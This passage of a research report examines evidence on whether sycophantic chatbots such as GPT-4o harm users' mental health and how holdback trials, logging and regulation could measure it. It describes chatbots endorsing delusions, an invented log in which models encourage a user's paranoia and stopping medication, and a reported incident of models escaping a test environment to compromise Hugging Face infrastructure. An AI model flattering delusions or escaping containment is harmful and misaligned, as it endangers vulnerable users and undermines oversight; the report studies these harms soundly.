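| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Memory of past chats, a profile from a survey, or neither | Behaviour |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute chat | The chatbot's instructions, its access to personal details, and topic | Behaviour and topic |
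| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Amount of use |

### Effects of a more agreeable or friendlier chatbot

In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" than the others on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). In the other two experiments, making the replies sound more human or saying that a person had written them did not detectably change either effect.

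These experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. Over three weeks, however, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people.

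Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness more finely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it in five amounts. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The friendlier versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and increased belief that AI is conscious by 5 points. Belief in AI consciousness was also the most common theme among the delusions in the support group's reports, though a five-point shift in a survey answer is much milder than a delusion.

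Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is good evidence against a substantial average effect over four weeks, but only weak evidence against rare harm. If the friendlier versions had lowered emotional health by three standard deviations in one person in 1,000, the average would have fallen by only 0.003 standard deviations.

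Memory made little difference in either trial that randomised it. Kirk and colleagues found that it had no effect on emotional or social health. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it remembered them. These results count somewhat against the theory that ChatGPT's expanded memory caused much of the harm. But the trials tested a few weeks of short daily chats, which may not resemble months of long ones.

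### Chosen use and assigned use

Fang and colleagues gave everyone in their month-long trial GPT-4o, so the trial can't compare it with another model. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes, including more loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

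The trial also found that people randomly assigned a voice designed to be emotionally engaging talked for 6.16 minutes a day, 11% longer than people assigned a neutral voice (5.56 minutes). Text users averaged 4.35 minutes, though typing and talking may take different amounts of time. A chatbot's manner can therefore lead people to use it for longer, which makes it risky to hold use constant when comparing versions.

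The researchers held daily usage time constant in their main analysis, which found voice users slightly less lonely than text users. This is closer to a direct effect than a total one, and the adjustment can also reintroduce confounding. Someone who types for six minutes a day is an unusually keen text user, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for that long is average, so the analysis no longer compares similar people. A later paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

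Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on the effects of the amount of use. They paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and two weeks after the experiment ended the difference was 0.16. Emotional state and general well-being did not detectably change.

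This result suggests that the link between use and loneliness is partly causal, even among people who mostly use AI for work. But giving up AI helped the heaviest daily users no more than the others, although one might expect it to help them more if extra minutes of use caused more loneliness. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the people most attached to a chatbot.

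### Why these trials could not detect the reported harms

Researchers running a trial have a duty to protect participants, and doing so can remove the hazard they would need to study. Luettgau and colleagues screened every GPT-4o reply and replaced those that looked harmful. Without this screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

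The GPT-4o trial shows that people act on a chatbot's advice. About 75% of participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with the chatbot said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of those who had only chatted about hobbies. The two groups showed no lasting difference in well-being.

The trials were also far too small. The seven in the table had about 10,700 participants in total. If a chatbot seriously harmed 2 people in 10,000, we would expect about two cases among these participants, even if all of them had used that chatbot for long enough to be at risk.

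### How a random holdback would work

A company could run a much larger trial by keeping a random group of users on the old model when it changes the default. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI could have moved most people to GPT-5 and kept a random group on GPT-4o for six months. The difference in harm between the groups would estimate the total effect of GPT-4o relative to GPT-5.

The company would randomly assign each person, rather than each conversation, to a model, so that nobody switched models between chats. It would also have to keep both models unchanged throughout the trial. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour reversed within two months while its name stayed the same, and a trial that spanned such a change would average the effects of two different treatments. Memory, routing and crisis features should be the same for both groups.

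Existing users and new users need separate comparisons. Many people grieved when they lost GPT-4o, so a trial among existing users would measure the effect of losing a model along with the effect of the model itself. New users would have no earlier model to miss, so randomly assigning them to one of the two models would show how each affects people who start with it.

#### People who switch models

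Some people in the GPT-5 group would pay to get GPT-4o back. Counting them as GPT-4o users would undo the randomisation. Suppose each group has a million people, of whom 10,000 are vulnerable, and 1% of the vulnerable come to harm whichever model they use. Each group then has 100 harms, and the models are equally safe. If half of the vulnerable people in the GPT-5 group switch back to GPT-4o, counting people by the model they use would attribute 150 harms to GPT-4o and 50 to GPT-5.

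| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms by assigned group | 100 among 1,000,000 | 100 among 1,000,000 |
| Harms by model used | 150 among 1,005,000 | 50 among 995,000 |

GPT-4o looks three times as dangerous if we compare people by the model they used. Comparing them by assigned group, which trial statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis, correctly shows no difference.

The method has a cost when the models really do differ, because switching makes the groups more alike. If GPT-4o doubles the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and a typical 10% of the GPT-5 group go back to it, the GPT-5 group's risk rises to 1.1 in 10,000. The measured difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Analysts can correct for this by dividing by the difference in GPT-4o use between the groups:

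effect of the model = (2 − 1.1) ÷ (100% − 10%) = 1 in 10,000

This gives the effect on people whose model depended on their assignment. It assumes that the assignment affected harm only by changing which model they used, which would be false if losing GPT-4o was itself distressing.

#### Outcomes and people who leave

The company should choose its main outcome before the trial begins, for example hospital admissions for psychosis or mania, suicide attempts and deaths. It can't rely on chats to find these events, because people may be more willing to mention a hospital stay to a model they like. Others will stop using ChatGPT before any harm appears, perhaps because of the model they got. Health records would cover both groups equally, if the company could lawfully link them to accounts.

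#### When to stop

An independent committee should check the results during the trial and end it if one model is clearly worse. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the committee looks five times and stops whenever the difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, it will wrongly stop about 14% of trials in which the models are equally safe. Requiring a stricter level of about 1.6% at each look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The committee might reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, since a false alarm about harm only means that some people lose a safe model.

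#### Spillover between users

Someone in the GPT-5 group might read a partner's GPT-4o conversations, or join a forum where people trade prompts that produce mystical replies. Ratings from one group could also help train the model the other group uses. Leaks like these usually make the groups more alike, which hides some of the effect.

Freezing both models would prevent the leak through training. To limit the others, the company could assign whole households or towns instead of individuals, but this requires more people because neighbours resemble one another. The required number grows by a factor of

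1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users in each town and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of only 0.001, the trial would need twice as many people.

### How many people the trial needs

Let p₁ be the share of people who come to harm with one model during the trial, and p₂ the share with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

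n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000,

n = 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The table compares this with rarer harms and smaller effects. Its last row uses the background rate of psychosis from Jongsma and colleagues and assumes that the model raises it by 5% over a year.

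| Harm with the safer model | Harm with the other model | People in each group | Both groups as a share of 700 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million | 1.2% |
| 26.6 in 100,000 | 27.9 in 100,000 | 24 million | 7% |

Most of these groups are too large for any university to recruit, but ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Randomly keeping under 1% of them on GPT-4o could have made it possible to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000.

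These figures assume that researchers find every case. If they find only one in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 looks like 1 in 100,000, and each group needs 2.35 million people instead of 235,000. A trial limited to high-risk users would need only about 2,300 people per group if 1 in 100 of them came to harm with one model and 2 in 100 with the other. The company would have to identify these users before assigning the models, since a model might affect who later appears to be at risk.

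### Outcomes that appear sooner

Researchers could also measure an outcome more common than a breakdown, such as signs of delusions in people's later chats. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If signs of delusions are equally common, a trial with about 34,000 people per group could detect a doubling within weeks.

A model can change what people type without changing what they believe. If GPT-5 challenged delusions and half of the people who have them responded by no longer mentioning them, signs of delusions in chats would fall by half, although nobody had recovered. People may also mention more delusions to a model they trust, so these signs could rise even if the model persuades some of those people to see a doctor. A detector that reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages can introduce another error, because it may pick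 up the model's own wording.

Such substitutes can mislead, as a well-known example from medicine shows. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known sign of danger. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

In one of the chatbot trials, Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier versions increased users' attachment but had no measurable effect on their emotional health. Attachment might be an early stage of harm that takes longer than four weeks to develop, or it might be harmless for most people. Until someone follows such users for longer, a rise in attachment is a reason to investigate a model, but it can't be used to measure the harm the model causes.

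An intermediate outcome is more convincing when it lies on a plausible path to harm and researchers measure it outside the chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Researchers running a holdback could give a random sample from each group a similar task or an interview with a clinician.

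### What OpenAI's tests measured in spring 2025

OpenAI used randomised tests, known as A/B tests, to compare HH, the version that became the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, with rival versions. Technology companies use these tests to decide which version of a product to release. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's tests tracked how long people used the model and whether they gave replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

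HH did better on these measures, and people came back to it more often. OpenAI said afterwards that its automated tests had generally looked good too. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the test results more weight than those testers' judgement.

The tests were sound as experiments, but they measured approval, which can increase along with harm. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a relationship, yet they rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that counted only ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version.

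Short tests can also overstate how much people will like a model. Kirk and colleagues built versions that differed in friendliness. People at first rated the group that included the friendliest versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but after 20 sessions the lead was only 4 points.

Even a small test at OpenAI might have been large enough to study serious harm. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a test on 0.1% of them would have included 500,000 people, slightly more than the two groups of 235,000 combined in the calculation above. But the company would have had to continue the test for months and look for harm, and it did neither before the release.

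### Whether such a trial would be ethical

The obvious objection to a holdback is that it keeps people on a model because researchers suspect it of harming them. If GPT-4o raised the risk of serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, 235,000 people kept on it would suffer about 23 more serious harms than if they had moved to GPT-5. Most would not know they were in a trial, and some of those at greatest risk would be unable to consent.

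A company can reduce the expected number of extra harms by making the groups unequal. If nearly everyone gets GPT-5, the group kept on GPT-4o needs only about 157,000 people, and the expected number falls to about 16. If the company instead kept GPT-4o as the default for 700 million people because it didn't know the model was dangerous, the same increase in risk would cause 70,000 extra harms.

Staggering the release of the safer model answers the objection more fully. If a company can't move everyone at once, some people have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random is at least as fair as letting subscribers go first. But this defence covers only delays that would have happened without the trial. A three-week rollout can't reveal harms that take three months to appear, and prolonging it to find them would raise the objection again.

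Defenders of a holdback can also point out that OpenAI already assigned users to different models at random to see which one they preferred. That doesn't prove the practice is acceptable, since users may not have knowingly agreed to those tests either. But if a company is allowed to run such a test, it is hard to argue that it shouldn't be allowed to check whether the test hurt anyone. If the test is safe enough to run, counting admissions and suicide attempts adds no risk from the models, although it raises privacy questions.

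The case for a holdback is strongest while people disagree about which model is safer. That case weakened for GPT-4o as replay tests showed how much more often the model endorsed delusions than OpenAI's later models, and OpenAI has since retired it from ChatGPT. But the people who tried HH and the alternative versions in spring 2025 have already taken part in an experiment. If OpenAI still knows who was in each group, it could compare their outcomes without exposing anyone to GPT-4o again. Most of them would have received the same version once the update went out to everyone, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the earlier exposure.

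## Records a lab would need to keep and release

OpenAI could still compare the people in its spring 2025 tests only if it kept records of which version each person got, when they got it, and what else about ChatGPT changed for them in the same months. Most of this information takes up little space and contains nothing intimate, but nobody can reconstruct it later if the company did not save it.

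### The records and what each is for

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with start and end dates | Which of GPT-4o's several versions wrote a reply? |
| System prompt | Did replies change because the standing instructions changed? |
| Memory settings, and what the model received from earlier chats | Did an old conversation influence this one? |
| Routing decision for each message | Which model actually answered? |
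| Whether the user chose the model or got it by default | Do this model's users differ from other people? |
| Experiment assignment | Who got a version purely by chance? |
| Time and length of each session | Did use increase before the person became unwell, or after? |
| Safety interventions, such as hotline messages | Did a safety feature change the outcome, or did the model? |
| A random sample of conversations, scored by one fixed classifier | Did bad replies become more common from one version to the next? |

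*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar log, in which companies would save inputs, outputs, version identifiers and settings, along with a time-stamped history of model updates and changes to safety features. The guidelines are meant for tracing how an incident happened, and they don't include whether the user chose the model or which experiment the user was in. Comparing models requires both, as well as the same records for people who came to no harm, because logs saved only after incidents don't provide the denominator for a rate of harm.

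A classifier is a program that labels conversations, for example by marking replies that endorse a delusion. Suppose a company's classifier finds half of the bad replies in spring, and an improved one finds 80% in autumn. The measured rate rises by 60% even if the replies are no worse. Scoring samples from every model version with the same classifier avoids this. If the company has already deleted the old samples, it can run both classifiers on current conversations to see how their scores relate, though the relationship may differ for an older model with a different style.

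The sample must include conversations that the company's safety system did not flag. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and the system flags 100,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find a seriously bad reply in 300, which implies 30,000 among all flagged conversations. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find a seriously bad reply in one, which implies about 10,000 more. Those would be a quarter of the total, but because the estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 250 to 56,000. The company would have to review far more unflagged conversations to estimate precisely how many its system misses.

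### A switch in the middle of a chat

In this invented log, a subscriber selected model A. The product has a router that can pass a message to model B when it detects distress.

| Time | Model selected | Model that answered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | A | A | User suspects a neighbour of spying; reply agrees that the signs are worrying |
| 21:47 | A | A | User mentions not sleeping; reply adds to the theory |
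| 21:49 | A | B | User asks about stopping medication; reply says this might clear their head |
| 22:15 | A | A | User says they will stop tonight; reply wishes them good night |

Nine days later, the user is in hospital with psychosis after stopping the medication. If the company stored only the model selected, an analyst would blame A for B's advice about the medication. An analyst who knew only the date and assumed the default model, say B, would blame B for the whole conversation, including A's replies encouraging the suspicion.

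The full log shows that both models contributed. Retiring A would leave B, which gave the worst advice, in service. But B answered after A had spent 45 minutes agreeing with the user, so it might have replied differently in a fresh conversation. Researchers could test that by replaying the last message to B with and without A's earlier replies.

The same missing field can also make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Suppose people who selected A send 10,000 risky messages, and the router passes 8,000 of them to B. If A replies badly to 40% of the messages it answers and B to 5%, A gives 800 bad replies and B gives 400. Someone who attributes all 10,000 replies to A will calculate a failure rate of 12% instead of 40%. The 12% is correct for people who select A while the router is running, but not for A itself.

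### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden change to a chatbot by asking it the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did this for 30 days from 13 September 2026. Twice a day, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms, and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

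On 27 September, the French company Mistral renamed its chatbot's incognito mode "Temporary chat". The chatbot's answers changed the same day. Average confidence in the scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and the comments explaining those scores grew from about 31 characters to 90. The change happened in a single step, with confidence lower on every later day than on any earlier day.

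Mistral had moved the account to a redesigned product. Its documentation named the family of models behind the old reasoning mode, but not the model behind the new one. Vasilyev could therefore date the change but not tell whether the model, its instructions or its tools had changed. Treating the month's results as coming from a single system would have given an average confidence of about 3.4, which is not accurate for either version.

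Even the date was reliable only for that account, because Mistral was moving its free and paid users in phases from 14 September. Two people who opened the same chatbot on the same day could have got different systems, so an outsider studying harm among Mistral's users could not have sorted them into "before" and "after" groups.

Other changes were even harder to trace. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgements than usual. The published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev never found the cause.

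This kind of monitoring works only if people start before the change, and it covers only the questions they think to ask. Nobody can now collect daily answers from GPT-4o for March 2025. Users can export their own chats, but one person's export cannot show how many others had the same version or what happened to them.

### Why retired models should stay available

Researchers often design a good test only after reports of harm have shown them what to look for. By then the company may have withdrawn the model. For example, two of the main replay studies tested only 2024 versions of GPT-4o, not the spring 2025 versions most relevant to the wave of cases.

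Transcripts are a poor substitute for a working model because they show only what it wrote to the people who happened to use it. With a working copy, researchers could remove the memory or change one line of the system prompt and see whether the bad reply disappears. They could also run the same test on the previous model.

To keep a faithful copy of a model, a lab would need to save the model weights along with the system prompt, memory settings and routing rules from the same date. These records are needed because GPT-4o behaved better in ChatGPT than through the API.

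A company has good reason to take a model that endorses delusions off general sale, but it can still keep a stored copy for approved researchers to run in a secure setting, where no vulnerable person would be talking to it.

### Linking records to health outcomes

Even perfect logs can't show who came to harm. As *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out, two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. The paper recommends that clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Ideally, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

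That design could show how conversations and illness develop together, but it starts with suspected cases. To compare two versions of a model, researchers need health records, but not chats, for everyone in both groups, including the great majority who stay well.

Company and health records can be linked through an independent centre. The company and the health service each send it names and dates of birth, but no chats or diagnoses. The centre matches the two lists and gives each person a code. The company then sends researchers the codes with each person's model version and hours of use, and the health service sends them the codes with any admissions. The researchers work on a secure server, never see a name and can take away only totals. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends such safeguards, including separating identifiers and using as little data as possible.

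The records for each type of outcome have gaps. Hospital records give dates and diagnoses but miss people who never seek care. Death records are more complete, but suicide is rare, and an official ruling can take months. Callers to crisis lines are often anonymous, so researchers may be able to compare only the number of calls in each area. Many chatbot accounts lack a verified name, so some could not be matched to these records. If matching failed equally often in both groups, the ratio of harms would still be right, but the study would need more people.

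Consent can introduce bias if researchers ask for it too late. People who blame a chatbot for a breakdown may be more willing to take part, and people who have died can't consent. A company running a holdback could ask for consent before assigning users to a model. If 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had agreed in August 2025, the study would have had 7 million participants, more than the 4.7 million needed to detect a doubling of a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000. However, researchers could use only people in countries with suitable health records. Volunteers might be healthier than other users, but the comparison between versions would still be fair.

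### The case for deleting chats

People tell chatbots about abuse, affairs and suicidal thoughts that they have told nobody else about. The longer a company stores those conversations, the more chances a thief has to steal them or an opponent in a lawsuit has to demand them. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers could recover sensitive information even after organisations took such precautions. If people know that the company keeps everything, they may also stop confiding in the chatbot, even when the conversations were helping them.

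Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data makes incidents harder to trace. A company can reduce this trade-off by keeping some records longer than others. It could store model versions, routing decisions and experiment assignments for years, but delete the text of ordinary chats within weeks, after scoring a random sample. It would keep transcripts longer only if users agreed to donate them.

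The remaining records would still need protection. A log showing that someone saw a suicide hotline message on 14 nights is intimate even without the chats. Researchers also couldn't search deleted text for a harm that nobody had thought of when the company scored the sample. Anthropic's study of disempowerment had to rely on user-rated conversations because the company had not retained ordinary ones. Losing that text is a real drawback, but a permanent archive of hundreds of millions of people's private conversations seems worse.

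### When the company has a stake in the answer

Families are suing OpenAI over deaths, so it has an interest in how any analysis of GPT-4o turns out. Its figures may still be right, but readers need some protection against selective reporting.

A company can guard against selective reporting by publishing an analysis plan before anyone sees the data, stating the main outcome, the comparator and the period. If a company compares two equally safe models on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one result will favour the new model at the usual 5% significance level. Without a plan, the company could publish that result and leave out the other 19.

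The company should also publish the number of users, at-risk conversations and bad replies for each model version, because a percentage reduction alone doesn't show how many bad replies were prevented. A 65% fall could mean that the share of replies that were bad went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. In a million at-risk conversations with one reply each, the first would prevent 130,000 bad replies and the second 13,000.

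Outside analysts need to be able to choose their own questions, run their own code on the records and publish without the company's permission. Experts who only rate replies the company has selected can judge how bad those replies are, but not how common they are.

The company must also commit, before it knows a study's results, to publishing them even if they are unfavourable. If it announces each study at the start, outsiders will notice when results never appear.

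### OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement only partly meets these standards. The company checked its definitions of harmful behaviour with outside experts, but did not cite an analysis plan published in advance.

OpenAI gave sample sizes for the clinicians' comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o: 677 for psychosis and other serious mental health problems, 630 for suicide and self-harm, and 507 for emotional reliance. For live traffic, it gave only percentage reductions, without starting rates or numbers of conversations. It attributed the estimated 65% fall in undesired replies about self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the model.

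OpenAI did not publish its detector's rates of false alarms and missed cases. WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reports that the company can consider a person's overall chat history when looking for signs of distress. A longer history may contain more such signs, so a model that kept people talking could increase the number of users flagged without making anyone more ill.

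More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice, but the company did not describe giving independent researchers access to its traffic data. WIRED points out that OpenAI designed its own benchmarks, and that better replies may not lead people to seek help sooner.

To its credit, OpenAI published the August GPT-5's low score of 27% on difficult mental health conversations. But it released that score alongside the replacement model's 92%, and it gave no score for GPT-4o. If OpenAI still has the spring 2025 versions of GPT-4o, it could run the test on them now.

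### What the law requires

None of the main AI incident laws requires a company to publish rates of harm by model version. The table shows each law's status in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Applies to new models since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Main requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents |
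| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the rules for general-purpose models | Serious incidents, with causes and the model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 | Crisis referrals and safety protocols |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Critical safety incidents |

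#### The European Union

The EU counts a death, or serious harm to someone's health, as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. That could include a suicide or a psychotic episode. Companies must report serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

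These rules took effect too late to cover most of GPT-4o's time as the default model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they applied to new models from 2 August 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o five days later.

Companies that sign the Code must look for incidents in the news, in research and in incident databases, and give users a way to report them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for serious harm to health, the 15 days begin when the company learns of the model's involvement. A family may need months to find the relevant chats, so the 15 days could begin long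 after the harm.

The Code also fits chatbots awkwardly. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", although it calls for assessing risk in context. A chatbot's memory, routing and break reminders are part of the system around the model. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to monitor their products after release, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to analyse the results. The authorities that receive incident reports are also not required to combine or publish them.

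*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. General conversation is not a listed use, so these requirements may never apply to ordinary ChatGPT use. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems. The template could specify the records that companies keep.

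Another part of the amendment, more useful for studying GPT-4o, puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system and to keep data needed to check compliance, and it can appoint outside experts. It might use these powers to stop a company from deleting important logs. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply give the data to researchers for a general health study.

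The Commission has only recently begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes a July incident, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Hugging Face case was a security failure, so it offers little guidance on how regulators would treat a user's delusion that developed over months of conversation.

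#### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents as deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A chatbot encouraging a delusion fits none of these categories well. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires incidents to be disclosed publicly.

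SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and requires the state to publish the data. But the number of referrals depends on how many people use the chatbot, how many of them are in distress and how reliably the chatbot refers them, and the law does not require a breakdown by model version. A company whose new model referred suicidal users more reliably could therefore report more referrals and appear to have a more dangerous product.

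#### A better incident form

Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard incident form that would supply some of the missing detail. Reporters must give the model's name and version, and can list several systems and the role each played, as the invented log would require. They also mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and can add information later under the same incident number.

The version field has no option for uncertainty, so a relative who knows only that the product was ChatGPT might have to guess the version. The form also has no specific field for whether the person chose the model. It has a space for the number of users harmed, but none for the number exposed. Regulators could collect exposure data separately by requiring companies to submit monthly totals of users, messages and at-risk conversations for each model version.

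## Judging whether a model caused one person's harm

Even a perfect study of overall harm would not show a family whether the model harmed their relative. In the earlier worked example, model A could account for 250 of 450 harms, but the totals don't show which 250. A court or doctor judging one person's case needs evidence about that person as well as about the model.

### From a ratio to a probability

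The usual way to apply a population result to one person is the probability of causation. If RR is the risk of harm with the model divided by the risk under the comparator, then

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If a model doubles the risk of a harm, half of the harms among its users would not have happened without it, so the probability that it caused a given user's harm is 50%. American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so some look for a risk ratio above 2. A federal appeals court applied California law this way in 1995, in a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The court added that a smaller ratio could be enough if other evidence supported the claim.

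In the worked example, model A raised harms 2.25-fold per user if it caused the longer use, and 1.5-fold per hour. These ratios give

per user: (2.25 − 1) ÷ 2.25 = 56%

per hour: (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 33%

On these figures alone, a family would win with 56% and lose with 33%, although both come from the same 450 harms. The 56% figure is better if A's agreeable manner kept the person talking, and the 33% figure is better if they would have talked to B for just as long.

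Either figure is valid only if the risk ratio is unconfounded and applies to the person in question. If A triples the risk for people with a family history of psychosis and has no effect on anyone else, the probability is 67% for the first group and zero for the second, whatever the average ratio is. The formula also requires that A protects nobody. If A did not harm any of the 200 people whom B would have harmed, it caused all 450 harms, and the true probability is 100%.

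### Harms that would have happened later anyway

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the 1980s that the formula can understate causation when a cause makes harm happen earlier. Suppose 100 people would have had a breakdown between July and December with model B, and model A makes each breakdown happen three months earlier. A study that counts cases over the whole year finds 100 with either model. The ratio is 1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though A changed the date of every breakdown.

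Courts do not usually excuse a cause because the harm would have come eventually. Poisoning someone counts as causing their death, even though they would have died one day. The timing can still affect compensation, since bringing on an illness three months early is a smaller loss than causing a lifetime of it. Suicidal crises often pass, and someone who survives one may never attempt suicide. A chatbot that pushes a person to suicide during a crisis may therefore cause a suicide that would not have happened later.

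A valid ratio of 1.5 therefore shows that the model caused at least a third of its users' harms, and the model may have played a part in the rest.

### Weighing the evidence in one case

Evidence about the person can greatly change the probability that the model caused the harm. Suppose that probability starts at 33%, which is odds of 1 to 2. Suppose also that the chatbot talks the user out of seeking help in 20% of the cases it causes, but in only 5% of the cases that would have happened anyway. Finding such an exchange in the transcript multiplies the odds by four, to 2 to 1, and raises the probability to 67%.

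Mere agreement is much weaker evidence. If a sycophantic model endorses the user's delusion in 90% of the cases where it caused the harm and 80% of the cases where it didn't, finding an endorsement raises the probability that it caused the harm only from 33% to 36%.

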